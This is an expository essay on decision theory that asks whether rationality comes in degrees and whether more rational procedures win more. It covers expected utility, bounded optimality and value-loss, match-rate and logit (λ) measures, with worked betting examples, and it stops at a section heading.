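# Degrees of rationality, and whether more rational agents win more

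## Decision procedures, ideal actions and what counts as winning

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcomes of the options are uncertain. Its descriptive branch studies how people actually choose, while its normative branch studies how a rational agent would choose, whether that agent is a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theory, a neighbouring field, deals with agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In most of this work, "rational" means only that an agent's choices fit its aims and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside whether the aims are appropriate and the beliefs reasonable.

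People also call one investor or card player more rational than another, and they tend to expect the more rational one to do better. Both the comparison and the expectation are harder to make precise than they seem, because they depend on which action was best, and "best" can be defined in more than one way.

### The parts of a decision problem

A bet costs 100 to enter. It pays 200 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Decision theorists split a problem like this into acts (the options), states (the circumstances outside the player's control that determine each act's outcome) and outcomes (what the player ends up with).

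| | The bet pays | The bet does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +100 | −100 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The table alone doesn't settle what to do, since accepting is better in one column and worse in the other. The agent also needs credences and utilities. A credence is how probable the agent takes a state to be, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly so), and the credences across all the states add up to 1. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. Suppes (1981), in *The Limits of Rationality*, insists that both are essential, because someone who has beliefs but no values has no idea what to choose, and values without beliefs can easily lead to foolish choices.

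The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights. For accepting the bet, if each unit of money counts as one unit of utility, that is

*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × (−100) = 200*p* − 100.

Accepting yields +100 or −100 and declining yields 0, so the break-even point is *p* = 0.5. A player who believes that *p* = 0.6 expects +20 from accepting. If the true chance is 0.4, the bet loses 20 on average. "Expects" is slightly misleading, as the textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* points out, because no single play can yield +20 or −20.

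Treating money as utility is a simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper would be foolish to, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The simplification matters little when the stakes are small relative to the player's wealth.

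Utilities must also show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is preferred. In the same entry, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If carrying it has a utility of 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order, but now leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities or adding 7 to each doesn't change which act ranks highest.

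### Acts and procedures

Accepting the bet is an action. A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes a situation and the available information about it, and returns an action. It covers many problems, including ones the player hasn't met yet.

Different procedures can lead to the same act. If the player's credence that the bet pays is 0.6, they will accept it whether they follow "accept every bet", "accept whenever a win is more likely than not", or "choose the act with the highest expected utility". If the payout is cut from 200 to 150, accepting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 150 − 100 = −10, and only the last procedure leads the player to decline. Seeing the player accept the original bet would therefore not show which of the three they used.

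The reverse mistake is to credit a procedure for choosing the right act when it did so for poor reasons. Worst-case reasoning, or maximin, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modelling Rational Agents* applies it to a forager who has a mushroom that is probably delicious (credence 0.8, utility +1) but possibly deadly (credence 0.2, utility −100), where going hungry has utility −1. Eating has an expected utility of −19.2, so maximin is right to reject the mushroom. The paper then considers a farmer whose 100 sheep will die without an antidote that fails for one sheep in a thousand. The worst case is that the whole flock dies either way, so maximin gives no reason to treat them, and it recommends against treatment if the antidote costs anything. Maximin also rejects the 100-for-200 bet even at *p* = 0.99, where accepting has an expected value of +98.

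The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* takes the more usual view that expected utility is a standard for assessing what procedures produce, although an agent could also use it as a procedure by calculating it before each choice. A player who acts from habit or a rule of thumb meets the standard if the acts are the ones the calculations would have picked. It therefore makes sense to define the ideal action separately from any way of finding it, as the action that a stated decision theory ranks highest, given stated probabilities and values.

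### Three actions that could be called ideal

The phrase "stated probabilities" doesn't specify which probabilities are meant, or whose. A thought experiment in *Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau, 1997) separates the possibilities. A machine makes devices of two kinds at random, half of each. Every device prints "heads" or "tails" by a quantum process, and the chance of heads is 0.8 for kind A and 0.2 for kind B. You know that the machine made the device in front of you, but you have no idea which kind it is.

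If kind B's chance of heads is raised to 0.4 and the 100-for-200 bet wins on heads, a player who knows how the devices come about has evidence that supports a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for heads. The player therefore expects to gain 20 from the bet. But if the device is in fact of kind B, the true chance of heads is 0.4, and the bet loses 20 on average.

| Standard | Probability that the bet pays | Ideal action if it then pays | Ideal action if it then doesn't |
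|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 1 or 0 | Accept | Decline |
| Best by the true chances | 0.4 | Decline | Decline |
| Best by the player's evidence | 0.6 | Accept | Accept |

Suppose the player accepts and the device prints heads. Accepting was right in hindsight and by the evidence, but wrong by the true chances. If the device had printed tails, accepting would have been right only by the evidence. Now suppose a second player with the same information declines out of superstition, and the device then prints tails. Declining was right in hindsight and by the true chances, but wrong by the evidence.

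Beebee and Papineau set out a principle for each standard. They first reject the hindsight principle, because if the outcome is still open at the moment of choice, even someone who knew every law of nature and the whole present state of the universe could not follow it. Acting on the true chances looks better. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis argued that science needs both objective chance and credence, and that neither can replace the other. Under his Principal Principle, roughly, your credence in something should equal what you believe its chance to be. *Chance as a Guide to Life* extends this idea to choices, using a bet that costs $5 and pays $10 if next month's rainfall exceeds 5mm. You can also bet against this on the same terms. If you know that the chance of more than 5mm is above 0.5, you should bet on it.

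So a player who learns that the device is of kind B should lower their credence to 0.4 and decline. The chance and the evidential probability differ only while the chance is unknown. Beebee and Papineau think the agent should then act on the evidential probability, or something close to it, namely the probability relative to what the agent knows of the set-up. They treat this probability as objective, so it holds even for an agent who hasn't worked it out. Their simplest case is a fair coin that has already landed under someone's hand, so the chance of heads is 1 or 0. If she offers you a bet that wins you £2 on heads and loses you £1 on tails, it is still sensible to act on a probability of 0.5, which gives an expected gain of 50p.

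The act that is best given your evidence is not always your best guess at the act that is best in fact. *Modelling Rational Agents* opens with an example of this, the Miners Problem. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and the water is rising. You can block one shaft or neither. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live; if you block the other, all ten die; if you block neither, one dies. In hindsight, the best act is always to block the shaft they are in. But if your credence is evenly split between the shafts, blocking either one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is therefore best given your evidence, even though it is the only act you know will not turn out to have been best.

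Ordinary language doesn't settle the matter because, as Hansson (2010) observes in *Objective or Subjective ‘Ought’?*, people use "ought" sometimes for what depends on the facts and sometimes for what depends on a person's beliefs about them. The evidence seems the fairest standard for judging how rational a player is, since the other two depend on things the player couldn't use. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. A pedestrian's death in a freak accident, for example, doesn't make the decision to cross the street foolish.

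A person's beliefs can also fail to match her evidence. Beebee and Papineau describe Betty, who has ordinary information about coins but a credence of 0.9 that any given coin will land heads. Offered the 100-for-200 bet on heads, she expects +80 from a bet that is worth 0, and she would pay up to 180 for it. Her choices fit her credences, so if rationality requires only that fit, she counts as rational however much she loses.

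### Winning, and why one result proves little

When decision procedures are compared, one wins if it gets a higher average payoff than the others over many plays of the same game. On a device of kind B, always accepting averages −20, tossing a coin to decide averages −10, and always declining averages 0, so always declining wins even though it earns nothing.

Which procedure wins over repeated plays of "the same game" depends on what changes between plays and what stays fixed. If each play uses a fresh device from the machine, half of the plays have an expected value of +60 and half −20, so always accepting averages +20. If every play uses the same device of kind B, always accepting averages −20.

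Many plays are necessary because luck outweighs the difference in a short run. Against a device of kind B, the accepting player has a 40 per cent chance of being ahead after one play, about 17 per cent after ten and under 2 per cent after a hundred. More generally, by the law of large numbers, the average payoff over many independent plays of the same gamble is very probably close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law has limits as an argument about real decisions. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, and one course of a medical treatment can change the odds of the next.

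People nonetheless read a lot into single results. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a gap of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should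 not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error.

The player can still learn from a result. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. If you don't know the proportion of red cards, each draw tells you a little about it, but if you know the deck is standard and you put each card back, you learn nothing. The player facing the unknown device is like someone who doesn't know the proportion. One loss lowers the credence in kind A from 0.5 to 0.25 and the credence that the next play pays from 0.6 to 0.5, so the expected value of accepting again falls from +20 to 0. The loss is a reason to reconsider playing that device again, but it doesn't make the first acceptance a mistake.

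### Hidden structure

The kind of device is an example of hidden structure, which is a feature of a game that affects the payoffs but that the player cannot observe when choosing. Plain luck is different, because a player betting on a roulette wheel with known odds cannot predict the outcome but already knows everything there is to know about the game. There are four kinds of hidden structure, and the bet can be adapted to each.

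- **A fixed fact.** The device is of kind A or kind B, and it stays that way however often the player bets.
- **A rule.** The device follows some pattern that nobody has explained to the player, such as paying on every third play.
- **A prediction of the player.** Someone has forecast whether the player will accept and has set the device according to the forecast.
- **Another player's strategy.** An opponent who wants to keep the money sets the device before each play, by a method that the player can't see.

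Accepting an ordinary bet neither affects whether it pays nor gives any evidence about whether it will, so the main rival theories of rational choice agree on how to rank accepting and declining. They can disagree when the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, because causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news of performing them would be. Facing an opponent adds a further difficulty, since the opponent may also be reasoning about the player.

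Two questions remain open at this point. The first is whether a decision procedure can be more or less rational and, if so, how to measure its distance from the ideal action. Suppes thought that an action can be called perfectly rational only in very limited and usually trivial situations. If he was right, almost every real chooser falls short, and it is worth knowing by how much. The second question is whether procedures that come closer to the ideal also win more when a game has hidden structure.

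## Whether rationality comes in degrees, and what has them

Two players are each offered a bet that pays 200 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it is worth 100. One player pays 101 for it and the other pays 180. Neither has maximised expected utility, so both are simply irrational on an all-or-nothing view, but on a graded view the player who paid 180 is much further from the ideal than the one who paid 101.

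The usual definitions of rationality suggest the all-or-nothing view. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. An agent either meets that condition or doesn't. They add that no agent meets it outside trivial environments, because computing what to do takes time.

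The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives an example in which someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts of which you are already confident, so by the rules of probability you should be confident of it too. But you don't get the money, because you aren't confident of the answer when you need to give it.

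If every agent fails to be fully rational, calling one "irrational" doesn't distinguish it from the others. That is a reason to want degrees of rationality, but it doesn't show that rationality comes in degrees.

### Whether "rational" is like "tall" or like "flat"

Sorensen (1991), in *Rationality as an Absolute Concept*, argues against degrees of rationality by comparing the word "rational" with "flat" and "clean". A surface is flat if it has no bumps, and Sorensen holds that rationality is likewise the absence of faults such as bias, circularity, dogmatism and inconsistency.

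Siscoe's *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism* supports this with tests from linguistics that separate relative adjectives, like "tall" and "long", from absolute ones, like "closed" and "pure". Both kinds allow comparison. If you show people two pipes of different medium lengths, they can point to "the long one", but if you show them two partly open doors, they can't point to "the closed one", even though one is more closed than the other. "Completely closed" also makes sense, while "completely tall" doesn't. And you can tighten the standard for "closed" mid-conversation by saying that an aeroplane door needs to be closed and this one is still open an inch, but it would be odd to say that a snake needs to be long and this one, at thirty-one feet, isn't.

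To test "rational", Siscoe described two students, Tyler and John, who had got Cs on all their past calculus tests and had studied equally for the latest one. Tyler was very confident of an A+ and John of an A. Only a quarter of the 20 English speakers he surveyed thought they could point to the one with "a rational degree of confidence", so the word behaved like "closed". But when he asked 21 people to point to "the rational one" of Sherlock Holmes and Doctor Watson, most chose Holmes. Siscoe's explanation is that "rational" is absolute when it describes a belief and means "in accordance with reason", but may be relative when it describes a person and means "endowed with reason".

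The samples are very small, and the Holmes result has another possible explanation. The description participants received mentioned Watson's mistakes but none of Holmes's, so they may have picked Holmes because he had no visible fault, just as they would pick the only door that was fully shut.

Siscoe is arguing against philosophers such as Han Li, who hold that a belief can be rational without being the most rational one available. In *Belief, Rational and Justified* (2020) he classes "justified" as relative, which leaves room for a belief to be justified but not rational. But even if he is right that "rational" is absolute when applied to beliefs, absolute adjectives still allow comparisons. Gold can be purer than silver when neither is pure, and Tyler is further from a rational degree of confidence than John. So the linguistic evidence favours keeping the plain word "rational" for the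 top of the scale, but it doesn't count against there being a scale. A scale with a fixed top is also convenient for measuring distance from an ideal.

### Preferences made up on the spot

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim draws on the psychology of choice to argue that rationality comes in degrees. Decision theorists usually assume that a person carries the same set of beliefs and desires from one problem to the next, and they count her as rational if the whole set is coherent. Kim thinks the evidence is against people having such a set.

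In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues (1999), college students chose between job A, with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of vacation, and job B, with $36,500 and 5 days. Later they saw job A next to job C, which had 5 days of vacation and no salary listed, and named the salary for C that would make the two equally attractive. The majority chose B over A, then named a salary above $36,500 for C. But C at $36,500 is the same job as B, so their second answer implies that they preferred A to B. Other researchers have found such reversals with many kinds of choices and ways of asking, which suggests that people often construct a preference to suit the question.

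Kim objects to the demand that people ought to have a single coherent set of preferences for every possible problem. Meeting it would require considering every possible state of the world and every possible outcome, down to owning a donkey that wears a blue hat, and no human mind can do that. He compares the demand to playing someone a series of dog alarms too high-pitched for human ears, asking which are the most startling, and insisting that the ranking be consistent. Limiting the demand to whatever is relevant doesn't help much, since almost anything could turn out to be relevant in a game of chess, or even in planning a weekend.

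This is a good reason not to blame people for falling short of complete coherence, but a weaker reason to stop using complete coherence as a standard. Nobody plays perfect chess either, yet we can still call one move worse than another by the standard of perfect play. But a defender of the strict ideal who makes this argument has already accepted something like degrees of rationality.

Kim's own standard begins with a minimal sense of rationality. A person is rational in this sense if her preferences are coherent and fit the goal she adopts when she faces a choice. The goal determines which of her values count and how to trade them off. For example, a marathon runner might decide to finish unless it would do her lasting damage. Given that goal, she has to rank finishing with temporary pain above stopping in good health, and stopping in good health above finishing with a permanent injury.

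Coherence alone is a very lenient standard. Kim imagines Steve, who is indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, although one comes with a guaranteed flogging. If Steve's goal is only to make the most money, his indifference is coherent. His mistake was at a higher level, where he chose this narrow goal although a broader one could not have left him worse off. People who reverse their preferences between jobs may be coherent within each task, and even have a sensible goal for each, but they lack a coherent strategy for judging job offers in general. So a person can meet the standard at one level and fail it at another, or be coherent over a few problems or many. Kim concludes that rationality is more like competence than club membership, so it makes sense to ask how rational someone is, and for what purpose.

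Kim's account gives a profile more than a number. If one person chooses silly goals and pursues them consistently, while another chooses sensible goals that clash from week to week, Kim's account doesn't settle who is more rational overall. In a note, he also asks why anyone does better by being coherent across more and more problems. That question matters here because a measure of coherence is of interest to a player mainly if being coherent helps them do better.

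### A standard for people who make mistakes

Another way to deal with everyone failing to meet the standard of rationality is to lower the standard. The philosopher Paul Weirich did this in *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004), and Morton (2005) explains the proposal and its problems in a review of the book.

Weirich separates a choice, the mental act of picking an option, from a decision, the process that leads to it. If someone has plenty of evidence that the stock market will crash but takes her money out because of an ominous horoscope, she makes the right choice by a flawed decision. He then gives two rules. People who make mistakes but have few limits on their ability to correct them should correct the relevant ones they can, and then maximise utility. People whose thinking power is also limited should make a reasonable effort to correct their mistakes, given how hard that is, and then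 maximise utility. Some mistakes are past correcting, as in one of Weirich's examples, where a person who prefers trains out of an irrational fear of flying discovers that trains really are comfortable.

Morton doubts that this can work as a set of rules. Maximising may take so much effort that it gives worse results than a cruder method, such as satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough. Weirich answers that the effort of deciding should be counted too, in which case a maximising argument may itself recommend the shortcut. Morton replies that the agent is then actually deciding by another procedure, and that it might even be rational to decide early in life never to maximise again. He also notes that the rules assume you can tell which of your mistakes are correctable and how much effort correcting them would take. He suspects Weirich would call people who can't do this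 incurably irrational, though to Morton they seem much like ordinary people.

Morton's remaining worry is about sequences of decisions. The best plan may be to do A now and B later, even if you won't do B, and doing A alone will be a disaster. For example, a student might borrow money for a course that would let her earn enough to repay the loan if she finished it, and then drop out. Dropping out could be an easily correctable mistake, but she won't correct it.

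Weirich's standard is still pass or fail, although what it takes to pass depends on what a person can manage. Morton's alternative may be more useful to a defender of degrees. He says that few philosophers think there are rules that tell us what to believe, but that there are principles for judging the strength of evidence, and that decision may be similar. A way of judging how well someone decided doesn't also have to be an instruction they could have followed.

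### Thinking about how long to think

A degree of rationality could belong to an act, an agent or a procedure. Acts are the simplest to grade, since one can measure an act's value loss, which is the expected utility of the ideal act minus that of the act taken. But this grade ignores how the agent chose the act, so someone who picks the ideal act by reading a horoscope gets the top grade. Grading the agent fits the way we compare Holmes with Watson, but the same person may be excellent at poker and hopeless with bills, and an overall grade depends on how much each of these counts. Grading a procedure covers many problems without having to assess a person's whole life, and one can compare two procedures by running both on the same problems.

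Grading procedures means counting the time and effort that thinking takes, which creates a puzzle. Suppose accepting the 100-for-200 bet is worth +20 by the player's credences, and working this out takes time and effort worth 3. Working it out and then accepting is worth 17, so the ideal action is to accept straight away, which is worth 20. *Bounded Rationality* sets the general point as an exercise: if you can turn left, turn right, or calculate which is better and then turn, and calculating takes time or effort, then one of the two turns generally beats calculating. But a player who hasn't done the calculation may not know which turn that is.

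The player doesn't always have to calculate, since a habit or rule of thumb can lead to the same act. Most people brush their teeth in the morning without weighing the alternatives. Relying on habits and rules of thumb is fine in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one the player has to decide whether to stop and think.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. He called ordinary maximising "type I" rationality and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted by Russell and Subramanian. They interpret this to mean that an agent is type II rational if it ends up with the best combination of deliberation and action open to it. A type II rational chess player with a time limit for each move would choose, from the searches that fit within the limit, the one that leads to the best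 move.

But the player must first work out which lines those are, and that may take longer than looking at them. Similarly, to decide whether to spend 3 on a calculation in the bet, the player needs some idea of how likely it is to change the choice and how much that would be worth. Forming that idea also takes effort, so the player can ask whether that effort is worthwhile, and so on without end. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses the related puzzle that it sometimes seems rational for agents with limited powers to act irrationally as a result of rational deliberation.

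Kim faces a regress of the same form, because one can always ask whether a goal was the right one to adopt. He doubts that rationality requires anyone to keep asking. If it does, he suggests, some goals can justify themselves. Someone committed to being a good son can give that commitment as his reason both for adopting the goal and for using it to choose goals. Kim admits that this isn't always possible, since a person prone to self-sabotage may know that aiming at something is the surest way to miss it. The answer also seems to apply only to goals, and not to questions such as how long to think about a chess move.

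### Grading the program

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what gets optimised. They look for the best program that a given machine can run, instead of the best action or the best bout of deliberation. Call the machine *M* and the set of programs it can run *L*<sub>M</sub>. The machine will face one of a set **E** of possible environments, and each environment *E* has a probability *p*(*E*). The value of a program *l* is the utility of what happens when *M* runs it, averaged over the environments:

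*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program for which this is greatest:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in *L*<sub>M</sub>

A program's score already includes the effect of the time it spends thinking, even time spent deciding whether to think, so that time needs no separate accounting. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the perfect move if it had unlimited time, but in a tournament it would lose on time. Of all the programs that fit into the computer's memory, at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, even if nobody knows which.

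This defines only the best program, but we can place other programs on a scale by their shortfall from it, *V*(*l*<sub>opt</sub>, *M*, **E**) − *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**). Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on this shortfall for programs that a designer builds from learned rules. If each rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of each rule's quality is off by at most *e*, then the program's shortfall is at most ε + 2*e*. For example, if ε = 0.02 and *e* = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

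Their main illustration is a machine that reads zip codes on letters and sorts the letters into bins. It scores 1 for each letter it puts in the right bin and 0 for each mistake. It has to sort each letter when the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. It has several reading rules, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of rules to run in order, and when time runs out the machine uses the answer from the best rule it has finished.

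One of their numerical examples shows how the scoring works. Each rule has a quality, which for a mail sorter is the chance of reading the zip code correctly. One rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, another has 0.5 and takes 5, and a third has 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

Suppose the program runs all three rules, fastest first. With probability 0.2 the deadline falls before any rule has finished, and the score is 0. With probability 0.5 it falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only the fastest rule has finished, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. With probability 0.3 it falls after 7 seconds, when the 5-second rule has finished too, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The slowest rule would finish at 14 seconds, after every possible deadline. The total is 0.25, and no other program made from these rules does better.

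The same arithmetic can be repeated for a machine that runs every rule in half the time.

| Program | Score on the original machine | Score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.25 | 0.435 |
| Best possible | 0.25 | 0.455 |

Using only the most accurate rule is optimal on the fast machine but a mistake on the slow one. So a program has a degree of rationality only relative to a machine and a range of environments.

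For the sorter, Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 reading networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises from about 59 per cent after one second to about 93 per cent after three. At the best arrival rate, around six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The sequence's advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly, because it usually had some answer ready.

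These are simulations with an assumed accuracy curve and a very simple kind of program. An algorithm can find the best sequence before the first letter arrives, so the machine never has to decide how to deliberate. But the designer still has to find the program, and must know the running times, the accuracies and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger range of possible programs. They also define a looser standard. A program meets it if some fixed increase in the machine's speed or memory would make the program's worst case at least as good as any rival's on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex environments.

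The table also bears on whether more rational agents win more. On the slow machine, the 5-second rule scores 0.25, which is the best any program can do there. On the fast machine it scores 0.375, which is 0.08 short of the best. If an agent's degree of rationality is how close it comes to the best its own machine could do, the less rational of these two sorters wins. A small shortfall therefore predicts winning only among players with the same machine.

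### When no action is best

All of this assumes that there is a best action or program to measure from. Suppose a game pays you whatever whole number you name, and each extra unit of money is worth as much to you as the last. You could always have named a higher number, so there is no best action. Value loss is therefore undefined, and if only the best action counts as rational, nothing you could do is rational.

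A defender of degrees can keep the comparisons without the ideal, since naming 1,000 is still 900 better than naming 100. Length works the same way, as one rope can be longer than another although there is no longest possible rope. According to Morton, Weirich regards satisficing as a generalisation of maximising for cases where maximising is impossible, so that some large enough number would be acceptable. That is sensible advice, but whoever sets the standard decides where "large enough" begins.

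Sometimes there is a ceiling that no action reaches. If naming the number *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, there is still no best number, but every number is worth less than 1. Naming 10 falls 0.1 short of the ceiling and naming 1,000 falls 0.001 short.

Bounded optimality offers a different solution. A real machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must score highest. If the machine can print six digits, its best possible answer is 999,999, and a program that prints 1,000 falls 998,999 short. On a seven-digit machine, the same program falls 9,998,999 short. The shortfall is well defined in both cases, but it mostly reflects the size of the display, so comparing two answers directly seems more informative here.

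### When curing a fault makes things worse

The 100-for-200 bet shows that losing a fault may not make a person do better, even if it seems to make her more rational on Sorensen's view that rationality is the absence of faults.

Suppose the device is of kind B and the player has been told so. The chance that the bet pays is 0.4, and her evidence supports that figure, but she believes it is 0.6. She also counts every loss double, although by her own values a unit lost matters no more than a unit gained. These two faults can be corrected separately or together.

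| Credence that the bet pays | How she counts losses | Value of accepting, by her reckoning | What she does | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Double | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 | Declines | 0 |
| 0.6 | Normally | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20 | Accepts | −20 |
| 0.4 | Double | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80 | Declines | 0 |
| 0.4 | Normally | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 | Declines | 0 |

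With both faults she declines and keeps her money, but if she corrects only the double counting, she accepts and loses 20 on average. Weirich's rules seem to recommend that she correct it and accept if she can fix the double counting but not the false credence, since she should then fix what she can and maximise with the beliefs she has left. Morton opens his review with a similar warning that theories of ideal rationality can require steps that we can take but that turn out badly unless we follow them with steps that are too hard for us.

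The defender can answer that a degree of rationality measures value loss rather than the number of faults. By that measure, the player was at the ideal when she declined, and curing one fault moved her 20 away from it. The measure agrees with the results, and the defender has to give up only the idea that fixing one fault always brings a person closer to the ideal. A player with two faults then gets the same score as a player with none, which is awkward. Weirich's distinction between choice and decision helps with this, because the player's choice was right even though her decision was flawed, and the flaws would show up in other bets.

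How much they matter depends on which other bets she meets. Suppose her credence is always 0.6, but the true chance is 0.6 on some occasions and 0.4 on the rest. If she counts losses double, she declines every bet and averages 0. If she counts them normally, she accepts every bet, gaining 20 on average when her credence is right and losing 20 on average when it's wrong. Both policies average 0 if her credence is right half the time. Dropping the double counting gains her an average of 10 per bet if her credence is right three times out of four, and loses her 10 if it's right only one time in four.

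## Measuring how much value a procedure loses against the ideal action

A player who declines the 100-for-200 bet when it has a 0.6 chance of paying gives up an expected gain of 20. One who accepts it when the chance is 0.4 takes on an expected loss of 20. These are opposite mistakes, but both have a value loss of 20. In symbols, the value loss of an action *a* in a problem *s* is

*L*(*a*, *s*) = *EU*(*a*<sub>ideal</sub>, *s*) − *EU*(*a*, *s*).

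The ideal action has a value loss of 0, and no action can have less.

A procedure covers many problems, so its score is an average. Each problem gets a weight *w*(*s*) for how often it comes up or how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. The average loss of a procedure *d* is then

Loss(*d*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *L*(*d*(*s*), *s*).

If three bets in four have a 0.6 chance of paying and the rest have a 0.4 chance, always accepting loses an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5 per bet compared with the ideal action, and always declining loses 0.75 × 20 = 15. Researchers who study learning often add up these losses over a run of plays and call the total "regret". Over 100 of these bets, always accepting builds up an expected regret of 500, while a player who learned to tell the two kinds of bet apart would stop adding to the total.

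Value loss compares an action with the ideal one even if the agent couldn't have found it, whereas bounded optimality compares a program with the best one its machine could run. Two players who make the same move in the same position therefore have the same value loss, even if one had no time to find the ideal move and the other had plenty of time.

### Match rate and the logit parameter

A simpler score is the match rate, the share of choices that agree with the ideal action, but it can rank procedures very differently from the average value lost. Suppose a problem has three options: the best one, one worth 2 less and one worth 100 less. Procedure A picks the best option 90 per cent of the time and the worst option otherwise. Procedure B always picks the second best. A has the higher match rate, 90 per cent against zero, but loses 10 on average, while B loses only 2.

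| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 90% | 0% |
| Average loss | 10 | 2 |
| Best-fitting λ | 0.016 | 0.039 |

B never makes the right choice, but it loses only a fifth as much as A. A would lose less than B only if each of its mistakes lost less than 20. The match rate is more informative when all mistakes lose the same amount, as they do for the mail sorter. It also requires less information, since you need to know only which option is best, not by how much.

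The λ in the table comes from the logit model of choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected utility), so

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ × *EU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ × *EU*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. If there are two actions one unit apart, a player with λ = 2 picks the better one with probability *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 88 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 5 picks it over 99 per cent of the time.

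*Learning Game Representations from Data Using Rationality Constraints* (2012) interprets λ as a measure of how rational an individual player is. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) applies this to a security game in which people choose between gates over several rounds while the defence stays the same. The researchers find the λ that makes each person's choices most probable, then compare these values to see who is more rational. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) describes how the model extends to games in which everyone makes mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the logit formula and correctly allows for the others' errors.

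Fitting λ this way selects the value at which the formula's average utility equals the player's actual average. If two players face the same problems with the same utilities, the one with the lower average loss therefore gets the higher λ, as B does in the table. For ranking players on a shared set of problems, λ gives no information beyond average loss.

λ does add the prediction that mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than mistakes that lose little. This is often plausible, but it fails badly for procedure A. With λ = 0.016, the formula predicts that A will pick the best option 46 per cent of the time, the second best 45 per cent and the worst 9 per cent, but A never picks the second best.

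The parameter λ also depends on the payoff units. If a player accepts a bet worth +£20 on 88 per cent of occasions, the formula requires λ × 20 = 2, so λ = 0.1. If the payoffs are written in pence, λ falls to 0.001. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), which calls λ "precision", notes that adding a constant to every payoff makes no difference to the formula but rescaling the payoffs does. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore also report λ multiplied by the average range of utilities in a decision. For the bet, this gives 2 in pounds or pence.

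Their audit of 1,855 interactions among seven language models found other problems. Language models have a temperature setting that makes their output more or less random, so changing it can change λ without changing anything else about the model. In a bluffing game, the utilities used to fit λ came from an earlier description of the game and included a bonus for bluffing that the real game didn't have. The fitted λ therefore measured how sharply the models responded to the wrong payoffs. A record of how often each model bluffed also predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the logit equilibria they tried. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their λ values are summaries of behaviour that depend on the payoffs and the model, and they don't treat them as a rationality parameter.

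### Value loss in programs that learn

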